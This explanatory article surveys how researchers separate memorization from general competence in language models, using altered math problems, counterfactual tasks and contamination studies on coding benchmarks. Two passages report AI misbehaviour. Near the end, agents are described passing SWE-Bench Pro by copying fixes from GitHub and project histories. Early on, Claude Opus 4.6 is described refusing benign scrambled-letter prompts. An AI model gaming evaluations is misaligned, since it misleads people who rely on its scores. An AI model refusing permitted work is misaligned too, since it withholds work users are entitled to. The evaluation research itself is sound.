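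GPT-5.4 lost only 3 percent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent. Smaller models with public weights lost far more, averaging 53 percent for Nemotron-7B and 47 percent for Qwen3-30B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, mainly because it refused to process most of the prompts with rearranged letters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training causes it to classify such text as an attempt to get around its rules.

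Scrambled problems also test whether a model can unscramble the text. Gemini solved 99 percent of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in rows, but only 65 percent when the same text ran up and down in columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the grid. The smaller models probably failed for similar reasons, because scrambling breaks words into unfamiliar tokens.

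The good results show that the leading models don't depend on the usual layout of a problem. The models could still be recalling the answers, because these are the same as in the original problems.

### Why the results differ

The models differ in their training data and in how well they calculate. Larger numbers lower the scores of small models that make arithmetic mistakes, but not those of strong models. This difference in arithmetic ability alone could account for much of the spread in *GSM-Symbolic*.

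The drop in accuracy also depends on difficulty, and tends to be clearest on problems that a model can solve but not easily. If a model scores near 100 percent on the originals, changing them adds few errors, and if it scores near zero, it has few correct answers to lose. On the Putnam variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 15 percentage points in new settings. GPT-4o lost only 3.5, but it had solved just 6.5 percent of the originals, so its score fell by more than half.

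The baseline can affect a measured drop in accuracy as much as the changed problems do. Barker and colleagues built their 732 GSM8K variants from problems that GPT-OSS had solved, then measured every model's drop from 100 percent. By this measure, GPT-OSS lost 12 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 19 and Gemma 4 lost 26. But Gemma had solved only 1,627 of the 2,000 original problems, while GPT-OSS had solved 1,885. Gemma therefore solved at most 86 percent of those 1,885, even if GPT-OSS had solved every problem that Gemma did. If the 732 problems are typical of the 1,885, Gemma's real drop was at most about 12 points, and the same calculation gives at most 7 for DeepSeek-R1. The figure for GPT-OSS is probably too high as well, because the problems it solved include some it got right by luck.

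The same procedure lowered scores by 0 to 3.4 points on MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of simpler school problems. All three models could evidently apply a familiar method to new numbers when the problem was short and direct.

### Direct evidence of recall

A drop in score when problems are changed is indirect evidence of memorization, so some researchers have trained models on known problems or looked for traces of the problems themselves.

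Gulati and colleagues trained a model on their 100 original Putnam problems until it stopped improving. Its score rose from 23 to 80 percent on the originals and from 12 to 33 percent on the variants. By the recall formula, the final scores correspond to recall of about 70 percent of the originals. But there was already a gap of 11 points before this training, so part of the final 47-point gap may come from harder variants or earlier contamination. The variant score rose by only 21 points although most variants keep the original answer, so much of what the model had stored was apparently tied to the original wording.

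Xie and colleagues, whose memorization score appeared earlier, ran a more detailed experiment with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Bob is a knave," and Bob says, "Ann and I are of different kinds." If Ann were a knight, Bob would be a knave telling the truth, which is impossible. So Ann is a knave and Bob is a knight. Now suppose Ann says, "Bob is a knight," instead. If she were a knight, Bob would be one too, and his statement would be false, which is also impossible. So Ann is a knave, and because her statement is false, Bob is a knave too. Changing one word gives a puzzle of about the same difficulty with a different answer.

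The researchers generated such puzzles with a program and trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on some of them. The models eventually solved nearly all of their training puzzles but often failed when those puzzles were changed slightly, so they had memorized many of them. As they memorized more, they also got better at puzzles they had never seen, including ones with a different number of people.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for signs that models had seen test questions in training. They gave each model the first 60 percent of questions from MATH-500, a popular set of competition problems, and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 percent, without seeing the full problem. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. When the Qwen model was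 tested on problems published after its release, it completed none of the questions. This is about as direct as evidence of contamination gets without access to the training data, because a model cannot deduce the exact wording of the rest of a question from its beginning.

Several teams had reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics under reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The apparent gains on the older tests may have come from the training drawing out memorized answers.

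Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also the model that lost 14 points on Yao and colleagues' AMC variants. The two results support each other, though they concern different problems. If the variants were as hard as the original AMC problems, the recall formula implies that the model recalled about 18 percent of the originals.

### Problems without a known answer

None of these tests can completely rule out that a model has seen something similar. Open problems come closer because there is no existing answer to memorize. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The Xena Project reported in November 2026 that about 45 percent of the papers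 came with proof code that a computer can check.

The model can't have produced these results by recalling answers, except where an overlooked paper had already settled a problem. It certainly used known techniques, as mathematicians do, but it had to combine them into arguments that nobody had published. This is general competence as defined here, at a level that no variant of a school problem could reveal. The results also rule out any general claim that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data.

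How reliable a model needs to be depends on its use. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model made progress on about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems it had worked on, mostly with a single prompt each. This is an extraordinary result for research, because a correct proof is valuable however many other attempts fail, and mathematicians or proof checkers can discard the failures. But someone who uses a model to check invoices needs nearly every answer to be right and may not notice a wrong one. Even a model that solves 99 percent of easy problems has only a 37 percent chance of getting 100 in a row right.

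The 372 results contain no information about that error rate. Most published tests on easy variants used older or smaller models, so they don't provide it either. OpenAI or an outside tester could measure it by giving the same model a few thousand school problems with new numbers, with several sets of numbers per template, and counting the errors.

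## Tasks whose rules or solution method are changed

Changing the numbers in a problem shows whether a model has memorized the answer, but a model that has memorized the procedure can still solve it. Some researchers therefore test whether a model can adapt what it has learned by changing the rule, as with the baker who counted in base 9, or by editing the problem so that the usual method fails.

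A model's failure to add in base 9 shows a limit to its competence at addition only if base 9 is not harder in itself than base 10. Most disagreements about these tests are about whether the changed task is harder in itself than the original.

### Addition in base 9

The term "counterfactual task" comes from Wu, Qiu and colleagues' *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They built 11 such tasks and tested GPT-4 and three other models on them. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the design.

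In the arithmetic task, models added two-digit numbers in five bases. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes twelve, which is one nine and three, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. For bases other than 10, the researchers used only sums whose answer differs from the one in base 10, so a model could not answer correctly by adding in base 10. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

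| Base | Plain prompt | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples | Control questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

The control questions test whether the model understood the changed rule, here by having it name the next number. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20. But half of the questions used numbers ending in 0, and the number after 10 is 11 in all of these bases. A model that ignored base 9 could therefore score 50 percent. GPT-4 scored 90 percent, which means it correctly answered at least 80 percent of the questions that did depend on the base. Claude 1.3 scored 47.5 percent and PaLM-2 53.5 percent, so their near-zero scores on base-9 addition are weak evidence about their ability to add.

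GPT-4 also understood the rule imperfectly. If it had handled each of the two columns correctly 80 percent of the time, it would have solved about 64 percent of the sums. It solved far fewer, so its imperfect understanding probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10, since its sums have more digits on average. Results in other bases help separate difficulty from familiarity. Base 8 should be about as hard as base 9, yet with the plain prompt GPT-4 scored 82 percent in base 8 and 23 percent in base 9. Difficulty alone can hardly explain this gap. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both are probably more common than base 9 in training text.

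The worked examples, which went through a sum column by column, raised GPT-4's base-9 score from 39 to 88 percent. GPT-4 could evidently follow the procedure after seeing it, but it often failed to work it out from a description of the rule. This is a milder limitation than being unable to add in base 9. On most of the 11 tasks, models that did better on the ordinary version also did better on the changed one, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist.

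### Chess with knights and bishops swapped

In the chess task, a model read the first four moves of a game, two by each side, and had to decide whether they were all legal. In the changed version, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score about 50 percent. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 87.8 percent on ordinary chess and 53.6 percent on the changed version. The standard error for guessing is 2.5 points, so the second score is not clearly better than chance.

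GPT-4 always answered the control questions correctly, naming the squares where the knights and bishops now started. Naming a square takes one step, whereas judging an opening required the model to combine the new squares with the way each piece moves and the moves already played. Its errors on openings may therefore have come from losing track of the board rather than from misunderstanding the change.

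Despite its label, this task changes the starting condition, not a rule. The swapped setup is one of the 960 in Chess960, and every piece moves as usual, so a model that had learned the rules in a general form should not need new ones. The small chess model that Mészáros and colleagues trained made legal moves more than 99 percent of the time in Chess960 games, which suggests that GPT-4's trouble did not come from an inherent difficulty of unusual setups.

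Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt to changes like these if they had enough time, but they did not test any.

### Edits that break the usual method

A small edit can change how a single problem must be solved, just as switching to base 9 changes how all addition must be done. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American competition problems. Twelve doctoral students edited each problem in two ways, one that left the original method usable and one that made it fail. Both edits changed the answer while changing as little of the text as possible. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

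| Model | Original | Method still works | Method no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The scores of the two reasoning models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, hardly changed when the original solution method still worked, but fell 14 to 16 points when it did not. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that models depend on familiar patterns of reasoning.

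One objection to this comparison is that the second set of problems is harder, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Their editors raised the degree of polynomials, for instance, or made numbers too large for a solver to try every case. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also describes these edits as making the problems more complex. Hao and colleagues, who wrote the Putnam variants, object that such a comparison confounds difficulty with the type of change.

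MATH has a training set and a test set. If memory of the training problems caused the drop in scores, the drop should be larger on edited training problems than on edited test problems. But o1-mini lost 15 points on the edited training problems and 17 on the edited test problems. This check is weak because the test problems are also public, and models may have trained on them.

The weaker MetaMath-13B, a small model specialized in mathematics, solved 32 percent of the original training problems but only 7 percent of the versions edited to keep the same solution method. On the test problems, it solved 5 percent of the originals and 8 percent of the edited versions. The edits can't have added much more difficulty to the training problems than to the test problems, so the model had probably memorized many training problems.

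### Old methods in new answers

The wrong answers are better evidence of memorization than the scores. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the solver must find the probability that the three sit next to each other. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle. When the three sit together, this happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

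Another original problem asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation. The edited version changes the equation and asks only for the smallest solution. o1-mini solved the new equation correctly, finding 10 and 13, but gave both instead of only 10. It made this mistake in five of 20 attempts and made no other mistakes. The original problem was not in its prompt.

Huang and colleagues call this a form of memorization in which a model applies a learned technique without checking that it fits. This differs from storing an answer and resembles the error of the chess experts who saw a well-known solution and missed a better one.

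To estimate how common the error is, the researchers inspected 20 failures by each of two models and attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's and 25 percent of Claude's to memorization. With only 20 cases, the share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20 to 65 percent. If memorization caused 40 percent of all o1-mini's errors on these problems, the model would have scored about 87 percent without those errors instead of 78.5, recovering slightly more than half of its 16-point loss. The share among all its errors is probably lower, because the researchers drew the 20 cases from problems whose easier version the model had solved. Greater difficulty could therefore account for much of the fall, even if memorization accounts for a good part of it.

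Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. On the problems where the old method fails, the large models then solved many that they had failed before, but also failed many that they had solved. For most models the net gain was under 5 points. The new failures may mean that the old solution misled the models. But models also change their answers from one attempt to the next, so the experiment needed a second run without the old solution to show how much of the switching was chance.

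### Shuffled alphabets

A dispute about analogies shows how changing a task's rule can make it require a second skill. Asked what *i j k l* becomes if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, most people answer *i j k m*. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 students on such puzzles, and GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types.

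Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on similar puzzles in its training data. Hodel and West (*Response*, 2023) tested this with an invented alphabet and with steps of two letters instead of one. In a larger test, Lewis and Mitchell (*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024) moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet with each puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, people's scores stayed high while those of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. On the most complex ones, people and models both did badly even with the ordinary alphabet. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives overall averages from a version of the study with 136 people. People solved 75 percent of the puzzles, and the three models solved between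 35 and 49 percent.

Lewis and Mitchell also used control questions, which asked for the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet. The models answered most of these correctly, so they appeared to understand the change.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the puzzles now also required counting. In one of their examples, the alphabet begins *x y l k w b f z t*, and the solver must work out what *k w b f* becomes if *q a h v* becomes *q a h m*. In the full alphabet, *m* comes two places after *v*, so the solver must replace *f* with the letter two places later and answer *k w b t*. A model can use the familiar order of the ordinary alphabet, but with a new alphabet it has to locate each letter in a list, and language models of that time counted poorly.

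To test this explanation, they let GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, GPT-4 used it to find the letters' positions, and then did about as well as people. It did significantly worse without code. A second invented alphabet gave nearly the same result, so GPT-4 had not simply learned published answers.

Some of the improvement may have come from step-by-step reasoning, however. GPT-4 usually reasoned this way with code, but without code it was instructed to give only the answer. One group of puzzles, which required extending a sequence by a letter two places further on, supports the counting explanation more directly. In nine of ten cases, GPT-4 assumed the step was one instead of measuring it with code, and answered wrongly. In the tenth, it measured the step with code and answered correctly.

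The measured failure rate also depends on the scoring. GPT-4 with code answered 50 of 120 puzzles incorrectly, but 23 of those answers followed another rule that also fits the example. For instance, if swapping two letters sorts the sequence, the rule could be "sort the letters" or "swap the second and fourth". Counting those 23 answers as correct would raise GPT-4's score from 58 to 78 percent. People made errors of this kind at a similar rate in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

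The reply shows that failure with a shuffled alphabet does not prove an inability to draw analogies, but it does not explain everything that Lewis and Mitchell found. They also used grids of digits with one entry missing, and moved the gap from the last cell to a random one. People did as well as before, while the models again did much worse, even though this task involves no alphabet. Moving the gap may still require a skill other than drawing analogies, since models that learn by continuing text have more practice at filling a gap at the end.

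### When a change adds a second skill

Suppose that a changed task requires the original skill, which succeeds with probability $a$, and also $k$ uses of a second skill, each of which succeeds with probability $c$. If the steps are independent and all must succeed, the model solves the task with probability

$$P = a\,c^{k}.$$

A model that always identifies the analogy ($a = 1$) and locates a letter correctly 90 percent of the time will solve only 59 percent of puzzles that require locating five letters. Its low score would look like a failure at analogies. A control question about one letter would not reveal the problem, because 90 percent accuracy looks like a pass.

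Testing people on the same changed tasks doesn't fully separate skill at analogy from the second skill the tasks require, keeping one's place in the alphabet. People rarely lose their place in a printed alphabet, so the second skill is easy for them and their scores stay high for a reason unrelated to analogy. A tester can instead let the system use a tool for the second skill, as Webb and colleagues did with code, or measure that skill over as many steps as the task requires. A tester can also compare changes that require the same extra work but differ in familiarity, such as arithmetic in bases 8 and 9.

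### Reasoning models and stated rules

Newer models handle a changed rule much better when it is described to them. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tests models on nine changes to arithmetic, such as making a plus sign mean multiplication, adding a constant to every result, or reversing the digits of each number. A program draws the details at random for each test. The model receives a description of the rule, a set of solved examples, or both. The table shows accuracy in percent.

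| Model | Neither | Rule only | 512 examples only | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 18.9 | 83.5 | 65.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 71.4 | 47.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 81.7 | 51.1 | 81.8 |

About 20 percent of the answers are the same as in ordinary arithmetic, so a model that does ordinary arithmetic scores about 20 percent. Most models did better when given only the rule than when given only 512 examples. GPT-5 was the exception, and it made few mistakes when given both.

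O'Brien and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers. Some match ordinary arithmetic, which suggests the model fell back on the old rule. Others are wrong under both rules, which suggests it tried the new one and failed. As Qwen2.5 72B saw more examples, the first kind of error became rarer on most tasks and the second more common. A total score doesn't separate the two kinds, so it can't be used to tell whether the model failed out of habit or because the new rule was difficult.

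The sorting works only if the rule is clear. In the changed-base task, the program computes the result in base 10 and converts only that result to base 8, so 123 + 10 = 133 becomes 205. But the sample description says the numeral system has changed to base 8. A solver who takes this literally would treat 123 and 10 as base-8 numbers and answer 133. The scoring would mark that answer wrong and class it as a return to ordinary arithmetic. Unclear descriptions may also explain why GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5 72B all scored between 81 and 84 percent with the rule alone, and why examples then helped GPT-5 so much.

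Training on changed rules did not consistently make a small model more adaptable. O'Brien and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on eight of the nine changes and tested it on the ninth. Its score rose 31 points when the ninth was a simple change of sign, but fell 26 points when the ninth was a swap of two digits.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found a similar contrast in computer code. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at predicting a program's output after a stated change, but scored below 50% when they first had to infer a hidden value from an earlier output and then apply the change. "Counterfactual" here means asking what would have happened in a particular case. This differs from following an unusual rule, and the extra inference makes it harder.

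None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. Repeating the addition task in bases 8 and 9 would be a simple way to check current models, but two-digit sums are probably too easy for them. GPT-4's step-by-step score in base 9 fell from 39 percent with two digits to 15 percent with four, so longer numbers would make the test harder. If familiarity no longer matters, a model should do equally well in both bases at every length.

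## Coding benchmarks with altered or newer tasks

Testers can alter a programming task in much the same way as a mathematics problem, and they can grade the answer by running the code. They can change the names and wording, what the program must do, or the *repository* (the collection of files that makes up a software project). They can also choose tasks newer than a model's training data, so that the model cannot have trained on them.

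### One function, two changes

This Python function counts the vowels in a word:

```python
def count_vowels(word):
    return sum(letter in "aeiouAEIOU" for letter in word)
```

For "Alice" it returns 3. A tester might change only the names, and reword the instructions to match:

```python
def measure(text):
    return sum(c in "aeiouAEIOU" for c in text)
```

The function still does the same thing, so a model that recognizes the exercise can answer from memory and swap the names. It fails only if it depends on the original text. A stricter test changes the required behaviour, for instance by counting only lower-case vowels:

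```python
def count_vowels(word):
    return sum(letter in "aeiou" for letter in word)
```

The correct result for "Alice" is now 2, but the stored solution returns 3. New names test whether a model relies on recalling particular text, while a new requirement tests whether it can follow the instructions when the familiar answer is wrong.

The lower-case change comes from EvoEval, a set of rewritten HumanEval exercises that Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) describe in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* GPT-4 rewrote the exercises in several ways, and the researchers corrected its versions by hand and tested 51 models on them. The table shows how far the models' average score fell relative to their score on all 164 original exercises.

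| Change | Average fall |
|---|---|
| Two exercises combined | 78.1% |
| Extra requirements | 58.7% |
| Unusual story | 50.2% |
| Small change to a requirement | 5.0% |
| Helper functions supplied | 4.9% |

The overall average fall of 39.4 percent is weak evidence about memory, because the three changes with large falls also made the exercises longer and mostly harder. The small changes give a fairer comparison, but they were made to only 100 of the exercises, which the models found easier than the rest. The average score fell by 24.0 percent when compared with those same 100 originals, and by only 5.0 percent when compared with the full set. Xia and colleagues judged the altered exercises to be about as difficult as the originals, although people can also overlook one altered word in a familiar exercise.

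Another part of EvoEval joins two exercises so that the result of one becomes the input of the other. In one, the program must add two numbers and then multiply the odd digits of the sum. A programmer who had already written both functions would need only one more line to combine them. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the joined exercises for which it had solved both parts, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 47 percent. GPT-4 Turbo had scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on the original exercises, so a high score on those did not guarantee that a model could combine them.

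### Problems from before and after the training cutoff

In *LiveCodeBench* (2024), Jain, Han and colleagues collected 511 problems published by three programming contest sites between May 2023 and May 2024. They recorded each problem's release date so that anyone could compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data end.

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60 percent of the problems that the site LeetCode published in May 2023, but almost none from September. GPT-4o's score also fell on LeetCode problems published after its training cutoff. GPT-4 Turbo, whose cutoff preceded all the problems, showed no such drop, so the later problems were probably not much harder. All the models' scores stayed fairly steady on problems from another site, AtCoder. DeepSeek's model had therefore probably trained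 on LeetCode solutions in particular.

Smaller drops in score are harder to interpret. Mistral's Codestral model scored 36.5 percent on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3 percent on later ones. If the problems were spread evenly over the months, about 155 were in the later group. The standard error of the difference would then be about 4.4 points, so the 8.2-point drop could be due to chance.

Later problems may also be harder. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) shows the contest ratings of o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high dropping sharply in recent contests, which seldom happens to people. This may be because organizers now write problems that exploit the models' weaknesses, to discourage contestants from cheating with AI. A human control group would not reveal this, because such problems are harder only for models.

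Other models can serve as the control group. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses models whose cutoffs fall before or after the whole test period, so they could have seen either none of the problems or all of them. Any difference between their scores on earlier and later problems should therefore reflect difficulty, and the study subtracts it from the tested model's difference. For one version of DeepSeek-V3, this left an excess of 5.1 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The excess was clearest when the researchers split the problems at April or May 2024 instead of at the model's July cutoff, so they do not claim to have detected a leak.

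*InteractBench* (2026) reports no sudden break in performance by problem year for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But each point on its curves averages all the problems from a given year onwards, which could hide a modest advantage on problems from one period.

A steady score across a model's training cutoff does not rule out contamination. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to transform LiveCodeBench problems without changing the underlying solution, and scores no longer fell after the cutoff. Similarly, when they tested models on research papers, scores mostly fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the abstracts, but not on questions that a model wrote from the papers. A date comparison may therefore detect remembered text only if the test repeats that text.

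If scores fell on the later LiveCodeBench problems only because those problems were harder, the drop should have remained after the problems were rewritten. It disappeared, which suggests that the models had memorized the older problems, unless the rewriting happened to even out the difficulty.

### Naming the faulty file from the issue text

Contest problems are short and self-contained, whereas most professional programming means changing a large existing project. SWE-bench tests this with *issues*, the bug reports and requests that users post on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. An AI agent receives an issue and the project's code from before a human fixed the problem. It passes if hidden tests that failed on the old code now pass and hidden tests that already passed still do. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects.

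*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested for memorization by giving ten models only the project's name and the issue text, without the repository, and asking which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76 percent of the tasks.

That figure alone is weak evidence of memorization. About 27 percent of the issues mention the file's location, though o3 still scored 70 percent on the rest. Someone who knows a project well can also often guess where a bug is. The researchers therefore also used 245 issues from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy and PyTorch. The best score on these was 53 percent according to the paper's abstract and 56 percent according to its chart. But some of these projects are very large, which makes the right file harder to guess.

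Newer issues from the benchmark's own projects are a closer comparison. The paper's chart shows scores of 43 to 59 percent on them, compared with 60 to 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but its text gives 50 to 68 percent for the newer issues. The chart's scores are about the same as those for outside projects, which suggests that the models remembered particular issues and gained little from knowing the projects. If the text's figures are correct, general familiarity with the projects may have helped more.

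Liang and colleagues also removed the functions that the human fix had changed and asked the models to write them again. In Claude 4 Opus's answers, 34.9 percent of five-token sequences matched the human version. The share was 18.2 percent for newer issues from the same projects and 13.9 percent for outside projects. Any correct solution shares some text with the original, so the differences between these figures are better evidence of recall than the first figure alone.

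A model that remembers an issue can go straight to the right file. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, and at most three in 88.0 percent. This is consistent with recall, but it would also happen if the issue text made clear which files to open.

### Projects with new names

Renaming everything in a project makes it harder for a model to go straight to a remembered file. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered SWE-bench Verified while leaving each fault in place. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the fault. The new names are consistent, so if *QuerySet* becomes *LedgerSuite*, *Query* becomes *Ledger* elsewhere. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three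 random versions of each altered task.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | New names | New order | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |

New names lowered scores the most, and rewording the issue had almost no effect. The score of a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7 to 42.3 percent with all four changes, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination.

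Rewording can lower scores for reasons unrelated to memory. *RealSWE* (2026) rewrites SWE-bench tasks in the style of real users' requests, and the share of tasks solved fell by 6.4 points on average. Such requests differ from benchmark issues in more than phrasing, and *RealSWE* suggests that users would get better results if they stated some things explicitly. The reworded issues in Chen and colleagues' study kept all the information a solver needed.

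To check whether their changes made tasks inherently harder, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on 110 issues from after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) both with and without the changes. This control is too small to settle whether the changes added difficulty. The same model lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a similar loss here would have been only four or five issues, which could easily be masked by random variation.

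The number of actions the agent took is more informative. With all four changes, GPT-5.4 mini needed 76 percent more actions on SWE-bench Verified but only 8 percent more on the new issues. The strange names were probably not a large obstacle in themselves, or they would have slowed the model much more on the new issues. Most of the extra actions on SWE-bench Verified were spent searching and reading. In one task from Django, a widely used web framework, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and submitted the same fix.

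But the agents may have lost the benefit of knowing Django's names rather than memory of the answers. Knowing those names helps with any Django task, including new ones, so by the definitions used here it is partly general competence. A programmer who had worked on Django for years would also be slower if someone renamed all of it. Renaming Django and testing agents on Django issues from after their training cutoff would help separate the two, because any fall in scores could not come from losing remembered fixes.

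### OpenAI's probes for recall

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the reasons.

OpenAI looked for contamination in its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash by having GPT-5 question them. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, the human-written fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details that model had not been given, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

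All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, though OpenAI does not say how many. The published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini received only a task's identifier, which consists of the project's name and a number. It described the fault, a rule that let usernames end in a line break, and gave the correct change. It could hardly have worked this out from a number.
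- Claude quoted a comment in the code word for word. But the comment was in the old code that the fix deleted, which an agent can read during the test anyway.
- GPT-5.2 received part of an issue asking Django not to query its database when the username is missing. It produced the right two lines, and OpenAI calls this the exact fix. But the model put them at the start of the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name. Its version would therefore reject some valid logins. A good programmer could also have guessed the two lines from the issue.

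Chen and colleagues estimated how common such recall is. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and compared its answers with the real fix. Each model showed some recall on more than 65 percent of the tasks and recalled details of the fix or its tests on more than 18 percent.

A successful probe shows that a model has stored something about a task, but not that it needed this to solve the task. A failed probe doesn't prove that the model has never seen the task, since training on a solution may help even if the model can't recite it. Altered tasks show how much the score changes, but the change may be due to difficulty or confusing names. Using both methods on the same model would be more informative, because a drop in score caused by memorization should be larger on the tasks the model can recall than on the others.

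### Faulty tests

OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 percent had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5 percent, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a correct program that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description.

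About 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are faulty. A system that failed all of them could score at most about 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

Faulty tests also give an advantage to models that remember the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A skilled programmer who doesn't know the original fix will probably fail a task like this. Higher scores on the benchmark could therefore mean that models remembered more fixes.

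### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI's probes had found fewer and milder signs of recall on this benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

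Agents had also passed by copying the fix instead of remembering it or working it out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that one leading model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A drop like this after a change in the test's conditions has nothing to do with what the model memorized in training.

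The repaired version appeared in October 2026. Engineers corrected 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its fix had to solve the task from the new text. During the test, agents can now reach only the model that runs them, and grading takes place on a fresh copy of the project.

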